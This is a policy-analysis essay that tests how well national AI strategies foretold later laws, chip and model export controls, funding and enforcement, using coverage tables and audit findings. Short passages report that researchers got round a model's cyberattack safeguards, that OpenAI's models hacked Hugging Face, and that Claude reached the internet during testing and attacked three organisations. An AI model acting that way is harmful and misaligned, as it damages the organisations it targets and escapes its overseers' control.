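Italy's AI programme for 2022 to 2024 consisted of 24 policies on skills, research and the adoption of AI by companies and public services. Chatbot developers would not have read it as a warning of regulatory action. The European Commission's 2018 strategy came closer to one, because the Commission promised to monitor how data protection law applied to AI and asked national data protection authorities to do the same.

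This is the strongest "broad aims" reply in any of the four cases, because the Commission named both the right law and the right kind of regulator. But it only asked every member state to keep watch, so readers could not have predicted from this that Italy would act or that the result would be a suspension. A much better clue came in February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, when the same authority issued a similar order against Replika, a companion chatbot. Few readers of AI strategies follow that regulator's decisions.

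### The chip export controls of October 2022

American export controls on chips have probably affected AI development more than most AI statutes have. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). From October 2022, companies needed a licence to send certain advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. Companies also needed a licence to supply Chinese factories making chips above set technical thresholds, and American citizens needed one to help those factories. The department would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories.

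The department announced the rules on 7 October. The first took effect that day and the rest within two weeks. The department invited public comment only afterwards.

The White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the order that launched the American AI Initiative, had the most relevant wording of any national AI strategy. Its principles included protecting "our critical AI technologies from acquisition by strategic competitors and adversarial nations". A defender of the strategy can reasonably argue that chips are a critical AI technology and China was the main competitor, so the 2022 chip controls put a 2019 principle into effect under a president of the other party.

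But the same sentence of the order also called for opening foreign markets to American AI companies, and the controls closed one of the largest of those markets. A reader in 2019 couldn't have known which of the two goals the government would put first.

Trump's order gave officials 120 days to write an action plan for protecting the American lead in AI, and allowed them to classify all of it. A government may therefore have planned measures that it could not reveal in its published strategy. Secrecy makes particular sense for export controls, because a buyer who knows that a ban is coming can stockpile. Low coverage of such measures in published strategies shows that readers could learn little about them in advance, but it is very weak evidence that officials had not planned ahead.

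Documents other than the AI strategies gave better warning of the 2022 chip export rules. In October 2020 the White House published a strategy for 20 critical and emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, and called for adequate export controls on them. It did not specify any chips or set a date, so the call was too general to count as an announced measure. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up, recommended restricting exports of chipmaking equipment and coordinating with the Netherlands and Japan. For AI chips, its *Technology Protection* proposed only controls to prevent their use in human rights abuses, so the 2022 rules went much further. The government had not adopted the commission's report as a strategy.

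The next warning came on 31 August 2022, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told investors that it now needed a licence to sell two of its best chips to China. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The law firm Covington (2022) said the speech previewed the controls, and according to Arnold & Porter (2022), the department itself linked the two at a briefing on 13 October. The speech came three weeks before the controls, and Nvidia's disclosure just over five.

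The controls have also outlasted many measures that governments did announce. The Wilson Center found in August 2026 that the Trump administration had not yet made major revisions to the controls.

### The June 2026 control on Anthropic's models

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's order of 2 June on a voluntary scheme for powerful models, states that the scheme does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

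Ten days later the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

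Officials had heard that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process.

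Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter on 26 June that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the control entirely on 30 June, 18 days after it began, following a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

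The most relevant strategy was the Trump White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack", including models, to every country willing to join an American alliance. It called failure to meet those countries' demand "an unforced error". A Canadian company reading this would have expected easier access to American models. But in June 2026 a customer with employees in Canada lost access to Fable 5 and sued.

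Other passages can be cited in the plan's defense. The administration wrote that "America must impose strong export controls on sensitive technologies" and urged allies to join in controls on the AI stack, which it defined to include models. It also told the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for security risks, including cyberattacks. The law firm Steptoe argued that those evaluations could prompt later regulation. On this account, the government looked for dangerous capabilities, believed it had found some, and restricted them.

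That explanation is coherent, but it depends on giving a general sentence about sensitive technologies more weight than a specific one about exporting models. The plan's recommendations on export controls covered chips, chipmaking equipment and cooperation with allies.

The order of 2 June is harder to judge. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration's later actions starkly contradict it. Read strictly, they do not, because its promise not to create a new power covers only the section on the voluntary scheme, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers. Still, anyone who took that promise as a statement of policy was wrong within ten days.

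Even a careful list of those old powers might not have helped anyone predict the requirement. The department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in a few named countries, yet it applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere. It also treated a model's reply as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, calls this a considerable stretch, since the user never receives the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Mayer Brown adds that the department had given the opposite advice about remote access to software three times since 2009, and that Congress was considering a bill to grant the missing power.

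The nearest precedent was a Biden rule of January 2025 that controlled exports of model weights. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) contrasts that hands-off position with the breadth of the June order. It also reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Nobody in the government has confirmed this, but if it is right, the company's dispute with the government was a better clue to the order than any policy document.

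### How much did earlier documents cover?

A rough estimate of coverage needs a list of adopted measures, and 17 national ones make a workable list:

- EU: the AI Act's rules on uses of AI, its chapter on general-purpose models, and the new product liability directive
- Italy: the order against ChatGPT
- South Korea and Japan: one AI statute each
- China: the six measures of 2022 to 2025
- Britain: the laws on self-driving vehicles and sexual deepfakes
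- United States: the chip controls, Biden's reporting duty for developers, and the control on Anthropic's models

Canada and Australia contribute nothing, because neither passed the law it had promised.

| What counts as an earlier announcement | Measures covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy that named the measure or its subject | 3 of 17 | 18% |
| Any official promise that did so, including pledges, speeches and expert reports | 7 of 17 | 41% |
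| The same, plus China's general targets for a system of AI laws | 13 of 17 | 76% |
| Any broad aim, such as security or trust | 17 of 17 | 100% |

The three measures in the top row are South Korea's statute, the EU's product liability directive and Biden's reporting duty. The second row adds the AI Act's rules on uses, Japan's statute and the two British laws. China's six measures account for the whole increase to 76 per cent, so that figure depends on the interpretation of one 2017 plan.

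The 100 per cent figure is very weak evidence that strategies predict laws. Nearly every government writes about security and trust, whatever it does next. "Security" covers the chip controls, but it would also have covered a ban on releasing model weights or compulsory testing of every frontier model, neither of which the federal government has adopted. The Action Plan can be read as covering both the control on Anthropic's models and a policy of selling those models to all of America's allies.

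The fairest figure is 41 per cent for somebody who follows official announcements in general and 18 per cent for somebody who reads only the strategies.

Both figures are approximate, and the choice of cases lowers them. The list includes the AI Act's chapter, the Italian order and the two American export controls because they were surprises. Without those four, coverage would rise to 23 per cent for strategies alone and 54 per cent for all official promises. A longer list might lower the figures, because it would include many more decisions by regulators, which strategies rarely mention in advance.

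## Promises of money and administrative work

Most of the text in a national AI strategy deals with research grants, training schemes, computing centres and tasks for ministries, not with law. Auditors and researchers have checked many of these promises, and their findings only partly support the idea that governments keep them more reliably than promises to pass laws. The idea is plausible because a government can usually keep such promises with a budget vote or no vote at all. People who think governments write strategies to impress investors expect this pattern, as do people who think events decide which laws pass.

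### Paperwork in American agencies

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) examined Trump's 2019 order launching the American AI Initiative, his 2020 order on how agencies use AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers searched for public evidence, across more than 200 federal agencies, that each requirement had been carried out. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent as implemented. All three texts were binding on agencies, unlike most promises in national strategies.

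A central office can do what a government promised while the agencies below it do not. The White House budget office published the guidance on regulating AI that the 2019 order asked for. The order also told agencies to submit plans identifying their legal powers over AI, but 88 per cent of the agencies the researchers examined provided none. Roughly half or more also failed to file a list of the AI systems they were using, which the 2020 order required.

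The researchers attribute this to a lack of leadership and staff. The change of president probably contributed, because the plans were due in May 2021, four months after Biden took office. But Biden had left the 2019 order in force, so agencies still had to comply.

The Wilson Center used a similar method for Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. It checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan was published, and counted 7 as completed, 54 as partly implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as not publicly verifiable.

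"Completed" here means only that an agency produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme, not that the output had any effect. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, has negotiated access to commercial AI systems for them. Congress's audit office found that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

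### What "not publicly verifiable" does to a hit rate

Thirty-three of the Action Plan's recommendations (32 per cent) have no known result. The plan's hit rate therefore depends on how a scorer treats them, and on whether partly implemented recommendations count as delivered.

| Treatment of the 33 unverifiable recommendations | Only completed ones count | Partly implemented ones count too |
|---|---|---|
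| Count them as not delivered | 7 ÷ 103 = 7% | 61 ÷ 103 = 59% |
| Leave them out | 7 ÷ 70 = 10% | 61 ÷ 70 = 87% |
| Count them all as completed | 40 ÷ 103 = 39% | 94 ÷ 103 = 91% |

An administration spokesman could cite 91 per cent and a critic 7 per cent from the same review, and both calculations would be correct.

Leaving out the unverifiable recommendations means assuming that they went as well as the rest. This is unlikely, because agencies usually publicise what they finish, so missing evidence more often means that little has happened. The top row is therefore probably closest to the truth for ordinary recommendations. National security is the main exception, because officials may keep finished work secret.

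Agencies were supposed to publish their regulatory plans, so a plan that nobody can find is a broken promise, whatever officials did in private. Stanford's 88 per cent is therefore a firmer finding than its 40 per cent, which is a minimum for how much agencies had done.

How a scorer treats partly implemented recommendations matters even more than how they treat unverifiable ones. Under the four verdicts used for laws, most partly implemented recommendations would be "still pending", because agencies have started the work but not finished it. The Action Plan's hit rate after thirteen months would then be 7 per cent, or at most 39 per cent if agencies had in fact completed all the unverifiable work. It would be unfair to read much into such a low figure so early, because a scorer could fairly expect published guidance after a year, but not a finished power line.

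### Why documents get finished first

The Wilson Center found the most progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document. It found less progress on those that depended on construction, appropriations (money Congress has approved), lasting cooperation between agencies, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

The Labor Department only had to write and publish its framework for teaching people about AI. Building data centres on federal land takes many more steps. The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, before the Action Plan came out, and later chose four for a first round. At one of them, the Savannah River site in South Carolina, officials have picked a company for lease negotiations. The company still needs a final lease, permits, and safety and security reviews before it can build.

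The programme to export American AI abroad has the same problem. Companies had sent in 78 applications by late August 2026, but the Commerce Department had not named any winners. A deal also needs a lender and a foreign government willing to take part.

If each party to a task has an 85 per cent chance of doing its part on time, independently of the others, a task that needs five parties has a 44 per cent chance of success (0.85 to the fifth power). In practice the parties aren't independent, since a determined president can put pressure on all of them at once, but tasks with more parties are still more likely to stall.

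The European Commission's record is similar. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the Commission had carried out most of the measures on ethical AI in its 2018 plan, including setting up an expert group and publishing guidelines and a report. But the Commission had also planned to launch a programme in 2021 to help public bodies adopt AI, and ordered a study instead. It had planned a support centre to draw up model contracts for sharing data, but the auditors found only an inactive blog.

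However, agencies don't always finish the documents they are supposed to write, as the missing plans show, and who has to write them seems to matter. The Labor Department could take credit for its framework, but dozens of agencies had to write regulatory plans that few people outside the budget office were waiting for. A forecaster should therefore trust a promise that one named body will publish something more than a promise that every agency will.

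### Hungary's goals after four years

Hungary's government published an AI strategy for 2020 to 2030 with 71 goals, many with exact deadlines. Ferenczy (2025), in *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, checked 22 of them against public documents in February 2025. Ferenczy, a student, chose the goals that seemed most specific and measurable, which may make the strategy look better than it was. Relying on public documents probably had the opposite effect, because officials may have done work they never announced.

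Some goals came close to what the government had promised:

- Money for a centre supporting AI start-ups was available in January 2021, six months early.
- A supercomputer of the promised size, due in March 2022, was running by the end of that year.
- The government's data agency was registered about ten months late, but by 2025 it offered 2,283 public datasets, when the strategy had asked for at least 100.

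Other promises produced few public results. Ferenczy found no detailed action plan for AI in medical diagnosis, which was due in March 2021, and no rating system for health apps, which was due that June. A university opened the promised centre on AI regulation and ethics, but Ferenczy could not find a website or any publications from it. The government also planned to train 100,000 people online, but no results are public. A gambling company took over the training campaign's web address after it expired.

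Hungary delivered a supercomputer but apparently not the action plan, which doesn't fit well with the idea that documents come first. Although a supercomputer is complicated, buying one is a single transaction with a supplier who wants the money. Delivery probably depends on how many people have to agree and how much each of them wants the result. The ministry responsible for the strategy also went through several reorganisations, which would disrupt long-running plans more than a purchase. Nobody has published the regular reviews that the strategy called for.

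Ferenczy's total of €4.65 billion for public investment linked to the goals greatly overstates spending on AI, because €4.36 billion of it is for smart electricity grids and a national digital identity system. The grid figure includes the investment plans of E.ON, a private energy company, and counts an EU grant twice, once separately and once in the budget of the project it helps to fund. Most of the remaining €284 million is for digitising healthcare and irrigating a state-owned farm. Ferenczy found figures for only half of the 22 goals, and direct support for AI in those goals comes to less than €100 million.

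### Money announced, allotted and spent

Government claims about AI funding often mix up three sums. Announced money is the figure in a strategy or speech, which can cover many years and include what the government hopes companies will add. Allotted money is what a parliament, ministry or agency has set aside, for example in a budget or a signed grant. Spent money has left the government's account. American budgets have a further step, because Congress can authorise spending without providing the money, as it did in the 2021 law on AI research.

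A government can announce far more money for an AI strategy than it allots or uses, as the second phase of France's strategy shows. In November 2021 the government presented a plan worth €2.1 billion, of which about €1.5 billion was French public money and the rest was due to come from companies and the EU. According to France's Court of Accounts, whose report appears in EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the government allotted €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025. By the end of June 2025, with six months left, it had used 35 per cent of that, or roughly €0.4 billion.

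The French auditors attribute the shortfall to slow starts, tighter public finances and a decision to move money towards generative AI, which nobody had planned for in 2021. That decision supports the view that events make strategies out of date. It seems to have helped the industry, since France went from one company building such systems in early 2023 to about a dozen. But the main aim of the phase was to spread AI through ordinary businesses, and the auditors found only very modest measures for that.

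The Commission's promises included raising EU funding for AI research and innovation to €1.5 billion over 2018 to 2020, and then to €1 billion a year until 2027. The European Court of Auditors checked this by searching the titles of funded projects for terms such as "machine learning" and adding up the EU's share of the signed grants. This method counts money allotted, not paid out, and misses AI projects whose titles don't include such terms.

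On this measure the Commission nearly reached its first target, with €1.4 billion. It signed another €1.4 billion of grants in 2021 and 2022 but should have reached €2 billion, mainly because the EU's new research programme started late. Legislators did not adopt the programme until April 2021.

The EU's broader target was €20 billion of public and private investment over 2018 to 2020, and the same amount every year in the following decade. Investment beat the first target, but the EU's investment gap with the United States more than doubled over the same years. The Commission had not explained how it chose the figure or how much each member state should contribute, so meeting it is weak evidence about whether the strategy worked.

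The table compares the announced and allotted sums for five of these promises and for Canada's first strategy.

| Promise | Announced | Allotted | Share allotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017: research institutes and scientists | C$125 million | C$125 million | 100% |
| EU, 2018–2020: research and innovation | €1.5 billion | €1.4 billion | 93% |
| France, 2018–2022: first phase | €1.5 billion | €1.3 billion | 87% |
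| France, 2023–2025: second phase | €1.5 billion | €1.1 billion | about 70% |
| EU, 2021–2022: research and innovation | €2 billion | €1.4 billion | 70% |
| EU, 2018 plan: testing facilities for AI products | €1.5 billion | €111 million by the 2024 audit | 7% |

The last row may improve, because the EU programme that pays for the facilities runs until 2027.

A law either passes or doesn't, but a government can deliver only part of the money it promised, so the scorer has to decide how much counts as keeping the promise. Two of the six promises (33 per cent) were kept if the government had to allot at least 90 per cent of the money, and five (83 per cent) were kept if half was enough.

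The fairest comparison is with the 21 legal measures scored outside the United States, since the American ones that arrived were mostly instructions to agencies. Eleven of the 21 (52 per cent) arrived in some form, and seven (33 per cent) as announced. Promises of money therefore arrived in some form more often than promises of law, but arrived as announced no more often. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and auditors tend to choose large programmes.

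Ministers can cut a budget line by a third without much public argument, while a bill that loses its majority produces no law at all. Strategies are a good guide to whether some money will come, which is easy to forecast anyway, but they are much less reliable about how much will come and when. A university or company needs to know the amount and timing when deciding whether to hire people.

### When there is no budget to check

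Many governments don't publish the figures needed for even this much checking. In a project for EUROSAI, the association of Europe's national audit offices, 12 offices worked through a shared list of more than 92 questions between May 2024 and December 2025. Only 5 of the 11 countries that answered the question about budgets (45 per cent) had a clearly defined budget for AI. In the others, the money was usually spread across ministries or included in general spending on digital services. Not every office got answers to every question, so the percentages come from very small groups.

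A government without an AI budget may still spend heavily on AI, but outsiders cannot compare that spending with its strategy, just as they cannot check the Action Plan's unverifiable recommendations. Results are also hard to check. Many countries reported that AI had made government work more productive, but officials did not consistently monitor and evaluate their projects, and they often focused on measuring efficiency.

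The auditors reported a shortage of people with the right skills in 11 of the 12 countries and financial constraints in 8. A ministry that can't hire engineers will struggle to spend its budget on time, even if the original promise was sincere.

Israel, which led the audit, had no approved long-term national plan when the auditors finished. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel's auditors surveyed 70 public bodies and found that 58 per cent had not received a dedicated AI budget. Even so, the bodies reported 144 AI projects, about a third of them already in use. Government offices evidently start using AI without a national plan, so an increase in use is weak evidence that a strategy promising "more AI in public services" had an effect.

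### Canada's institutes and Cyprus's programmes

Canada's 2017 strategy was unusual because it was, in effect, a line in the budget. The government announced C$125 million for three institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, and for research posts to attract and keep leading scientists. It chose CIFAR, a research organisation founded in 1982, to manage the money. By the early 2020s CIFAR had appointed more than 100 researchers to these posts, and in 2021 the government promised up to C$443.8 million more over ten years.

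Canada also had an easier task than most because the Edmonton and Montreal groups already existed, so the money mostly expanded work that was under way. The French government spread its much larger sum over many new measures and organisations. Promises to fund more of what an existing body already does are among the most likely to be kept. The same Canadian government's bill to regulate AI, which needed the approval of both houses of Parliament, never passed.

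Cyprus's cabinet approved a new AI strategy on 10 November 2026 (Cyprus News Agency, *Το Υπουργικό ενέκρινε τη νέα Εθνική Στρατηγική για την ΤΝ 2026-2032*, 2026). Its main aim is for Cyprus to be recognised as the leading AI hub in the eastern Mediterranean. The outline that the responsible minister presented in October included 16 flagship programmes by 2032 (Cyprus News Agency, *Στρατηγική για ΤΝ με 16 εμβληματικά προγράμματα έως το 2032*, 2026).

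Cyprus Mail's *Pros and cons of Cyprus’ national AI strategy* (2026) describes an earlier version of the strategy as stronger than a typical policy vision, but criticises it for lacking a single plan that shows each programme's cost and the organisation in charge. The government clarified responsibilities in the final version. However, it left most of the major costs to a later action plan and extended a key deadline (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus approves its AI strategy. Now it must fund it*, 2026).

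Because the sums are missing, a scorer can't yet write a spending test for any of Cyprus's 16 programmes. The action plan will make that possible if it gives each programme an amount, a year and a body to receive the money. Cyprus may still pay for the programmes. It can apply for EU funds, and the government may have preferred to agree on aims before costs.

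## Whether strategies foretell enforcement

After passing an AI law, a government still needs money and staff to enforce it, and the spending record suggests these may come late. The scorecards count a law as delivered when the legislature approves it, but companies may be able to ignore it for years if nobody has the power to punish them.

### From a law to a fine

After the vote, the law's duties have to take effect, which may take years. The government has to name an authority and give it legal powers, often through a second law. The authority has to hire people who can test an AI system or at least understand its technical documents. It then has to choose companies to investigate, prove that one broke the rules and impose a penalty that a court will uphold.

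National AI strategies contain very little about enforcement. The first strategies of the EU, South Korea, Japan, China, Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States set no date for penalties, no level of fines and no staff numbers for an enforcement body. A few indicate who might supervise AI. The European Commission asked data protection authorities to monitor it, and British ministers relied on existing regulators. China's State Council called for tougher discipline over data abuse but set no penalty.

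Some national strategies lack enforcement provisions because their governments had not decided to regulate AI. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Britain's 2021 strategy creates no duties for individual AI systems and that India's 2018 strategy has no rules on approval, audits or penalties.

### How the EU's dates moved

The duties in the AI Act start in stages, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the most important ones. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

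| Step | Date in the 2024 act | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Member states name their authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
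| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also exempts more systems. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting them. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

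In the preamble, the legislators blame late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The delays in setting up authorities were visible much earlier. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in May that at least half of the member states had not made clear which authority they would choose, less than three months before the deadline. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025).

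Industry pressure probably mattered too. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman told reporters there was "no stop the clock", but in November the Commission proposed a postponement. The number of missing authorities would have been a better guide to enforcement than the date in the act or the spokesman's denial.

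National governments were still behind schedule when the postponement passed. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 member states had named both authorities the act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. It knew of 12 others with legislation pending.

Ireland's government published its AI bill in August 2026, a year after the deadline. The bill would create an independent AI Office of Ireland and let regulators investigate and punish companies, according to Meath Chronicle's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). The AI Act already applies directly to companies in Ireland, but the government considered the bill necessary for the act to work fully there.

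Such delays matter more for hiring software than for chatbots. The Commission's own AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since July, with some exceptions, it has also been solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group.

### The AI Office's first four months

Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

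On 24 August, three weeks after these powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he concludes that the office now expects developers to have their documents ready.

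In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

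According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In early December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

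Any case may depend on the act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

The office's capacity is also uncertain. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers argued that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The July regulation directs the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff, but it sets no number, and funding depends on the usual budget negotiations.

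### South Korea's grace period and Shanghai's penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The science ministry also said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. A company that fails to tell users they are dealing with generative AI breaks the law but is unlikely to pay a fine before 2027.

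The 2019 strategy predicted enforcement fairly well. Its plan to allow AI products unless a law forbade them never became a legal principle, but the ministry shows the same reluctance to burden companies when it applies the act. As in Japan, the general attitude in earlier policy documents was a fair guide to how strict enforcement would be.

Shanghai's internet regulator announced action against several services in June 2025, about 22 months after China's rules on generative AI took effect. Geopolitechs calls this the first publicly disclosed case of its kind. There may have been earlier cases that officials did not publicise.

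The regulator found services that lacked the required security assessments or safeguards against banned content. It had ordered companies to take such services offline until they complied, but three companies put theirs back online without approval. Officials summoned the three, ordered them to correct the violations and opened formal investigations. One website had cloned a user's voice without consent, and another let users generate guides to exposing people's private information.

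The officials relied on older cybersecurity and personal data laws as well as the newer AI rules, partly because the generative AI rules set no fines of their own. The State Council's 2017 call for tougher action on data abuse and privacy predicted the voice-cloning case fairly well.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating the leading developers at about the same time as the EU. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people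 at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which predates chatbots by decades. If a company falsely tells customers that its safeguards work, the commission can treat this as deception without any law on AI. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

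Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggested that enforcement would decline. It called for the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The commission followed up in December 2025 by cancelling an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The plan therefore predicted how the commission would treat old cases, but it was a poor guide to new ones.

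The commission's own record was more useful for predicting enforcement. It had questioned OpenAI in 2023 under the same general power. In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

### Measuring readiness to enforce

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a framework for comparing how ready governments are to carry out their AI policies. It has 25 criteria in five groups, one of which covers feasibility. An evaluator scores items such as a regulator's mandate, staff and funding, the means of detecting violations, and the available sanctions from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). If the official texts are unavailable, the evaluator leaves the item unscored to avoid treating missing evidence as a missing policy.

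They apply the scoring only to the legal force of three documents. The EU and South Korean acts would each get 5, and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. They describe the arrangements in all eight jurisdictions without ranking them. The table combines their account, which runs to August 2026, with the enforcement record above.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Main limit on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
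| EU | Binding AI act | Late standards and national authorities |
| South Korea | Binding AI act | Fines suspended for at least a year |
| Japan | AI act with requests, guidance and publicity | No fines for companies |
| China | Agency rules, plus cybersecurity and data laws | Duties scattered across many texts; little public information in some sectors |
| United States | General powers of federal agencies; state laws | No general federal AI statute |
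| Britain | Existing regulators applying shared principles | Depends on each regulator's powers and budget |
| India | Data protection law; voluntary AI guidelines | Some duties not yet in force |
| Singapore | Voluntary AI frameworks; binding data protection law | No penalties under the AI frameworks |

The framework does not measure whether regulators enforce the rules, whether companies obey them or whether anyone is safer as a result. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that a well-drafted law can score highly even if officials barely enforce it. An effective regulator that publishes few procedures can score badly. They also leave out state and provincial law by default, which would exclude California's and New York's rules on frontier developers.

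South Korea and the EU have the two top marks for legal force, but developers don't face the same risk in both places. South Korea has suspended its fines, while the European Commission could open a case against OpenAI or Anthropic within weeks. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that later studies compare scores with enforcement records and budgets, which would show whether the scores predict enforcement.

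Broader rankings cannot substitute for direct evidence of enforcement. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and includes some evidence about implementation. The Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 governments but assesses how well they can use AI for public benefit, which differs from policing companies.

### What best predicted who came under investigation

Four enforcement actions allow a rough comparison of strategies, AI-specific laws and older powers.

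| Action | What earlier strategies suggested | AI-specific rules used | Older powers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | Data protection authorities would watch AI | None | Data protection law |
| Shanghai's action on generative AI, 2025 | Tougher discipline over data abuse | Rules on deep synthesis and generative AI | Cybersecurity and personal data laws |
| FTC subpoenas, 2026 | Fewer burdens on AI companies | None | Power over unfair or deceptive practices |
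| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Nothing specific | AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models | None |

Regulators used older powers in three of the four cases and AI-specific rules in two. The strategies gave a vague hint of enforcement in two cases and were misleading in one. Older powers therefore predicted enforcement best, though four cases can't support a firm ranking. The table also leaves out the many regulators that had similar powers and did nothing.

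As with the first responses to ChatGPT, part of the advantage comes from timing, and it may shrink as more duties under AI statutes take effect. The AI Act was already a good guide to the kind of company the EU would question, because it puts its heaviest duties, including incident reporting, on the few developers with the largest models.

Neither type of law would have shown which companies would face enforcement, but forecasters could sometimes have told from events. OpenAI had leaked users' data shortly before the Italian order, and the Shanghai companies had reopened services that officials had told them to close. In 2026 the EU followed up incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, and the FTC also asked about safety incidents. A good forecaster would have listed the regulators whose powers were already in force and watched for incidents they could act on. That method would miss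 similar failures that never became public.

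## Reading today's signals on frontier AI

Most official statements about frontier AI in late 2026 concern powers that governments don't yet have but might take later. The record since 2017 suggests five questions to ask about any such statement.

- What kind of document is it? Ministers named a bill on self-driving vehicles in Britain's 2023 King's Speech and Parliament passed it about six months later, but the 2024 speech had only a sentence on frontier AI and no bill followed.
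- Who must still act? American presidents delivered all five of the scored measures that their own departments could carry out, but not the one that needs Congress.
- Is there a date, a budget or a draft text? China's legislature put a law on cross-border corruption on its review list for 2026 and passed it that November, while the AI law had no official draft or place on the list and did not move.
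- Can the next government cancel it? Trump ended Biden's reporting duty for AI developers on his first day back in office, but the research programmes that Congress had put into a statute survived two changes of president.
- Would an incident change it? Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models because of reports that researchers had got round one model's safeguards.

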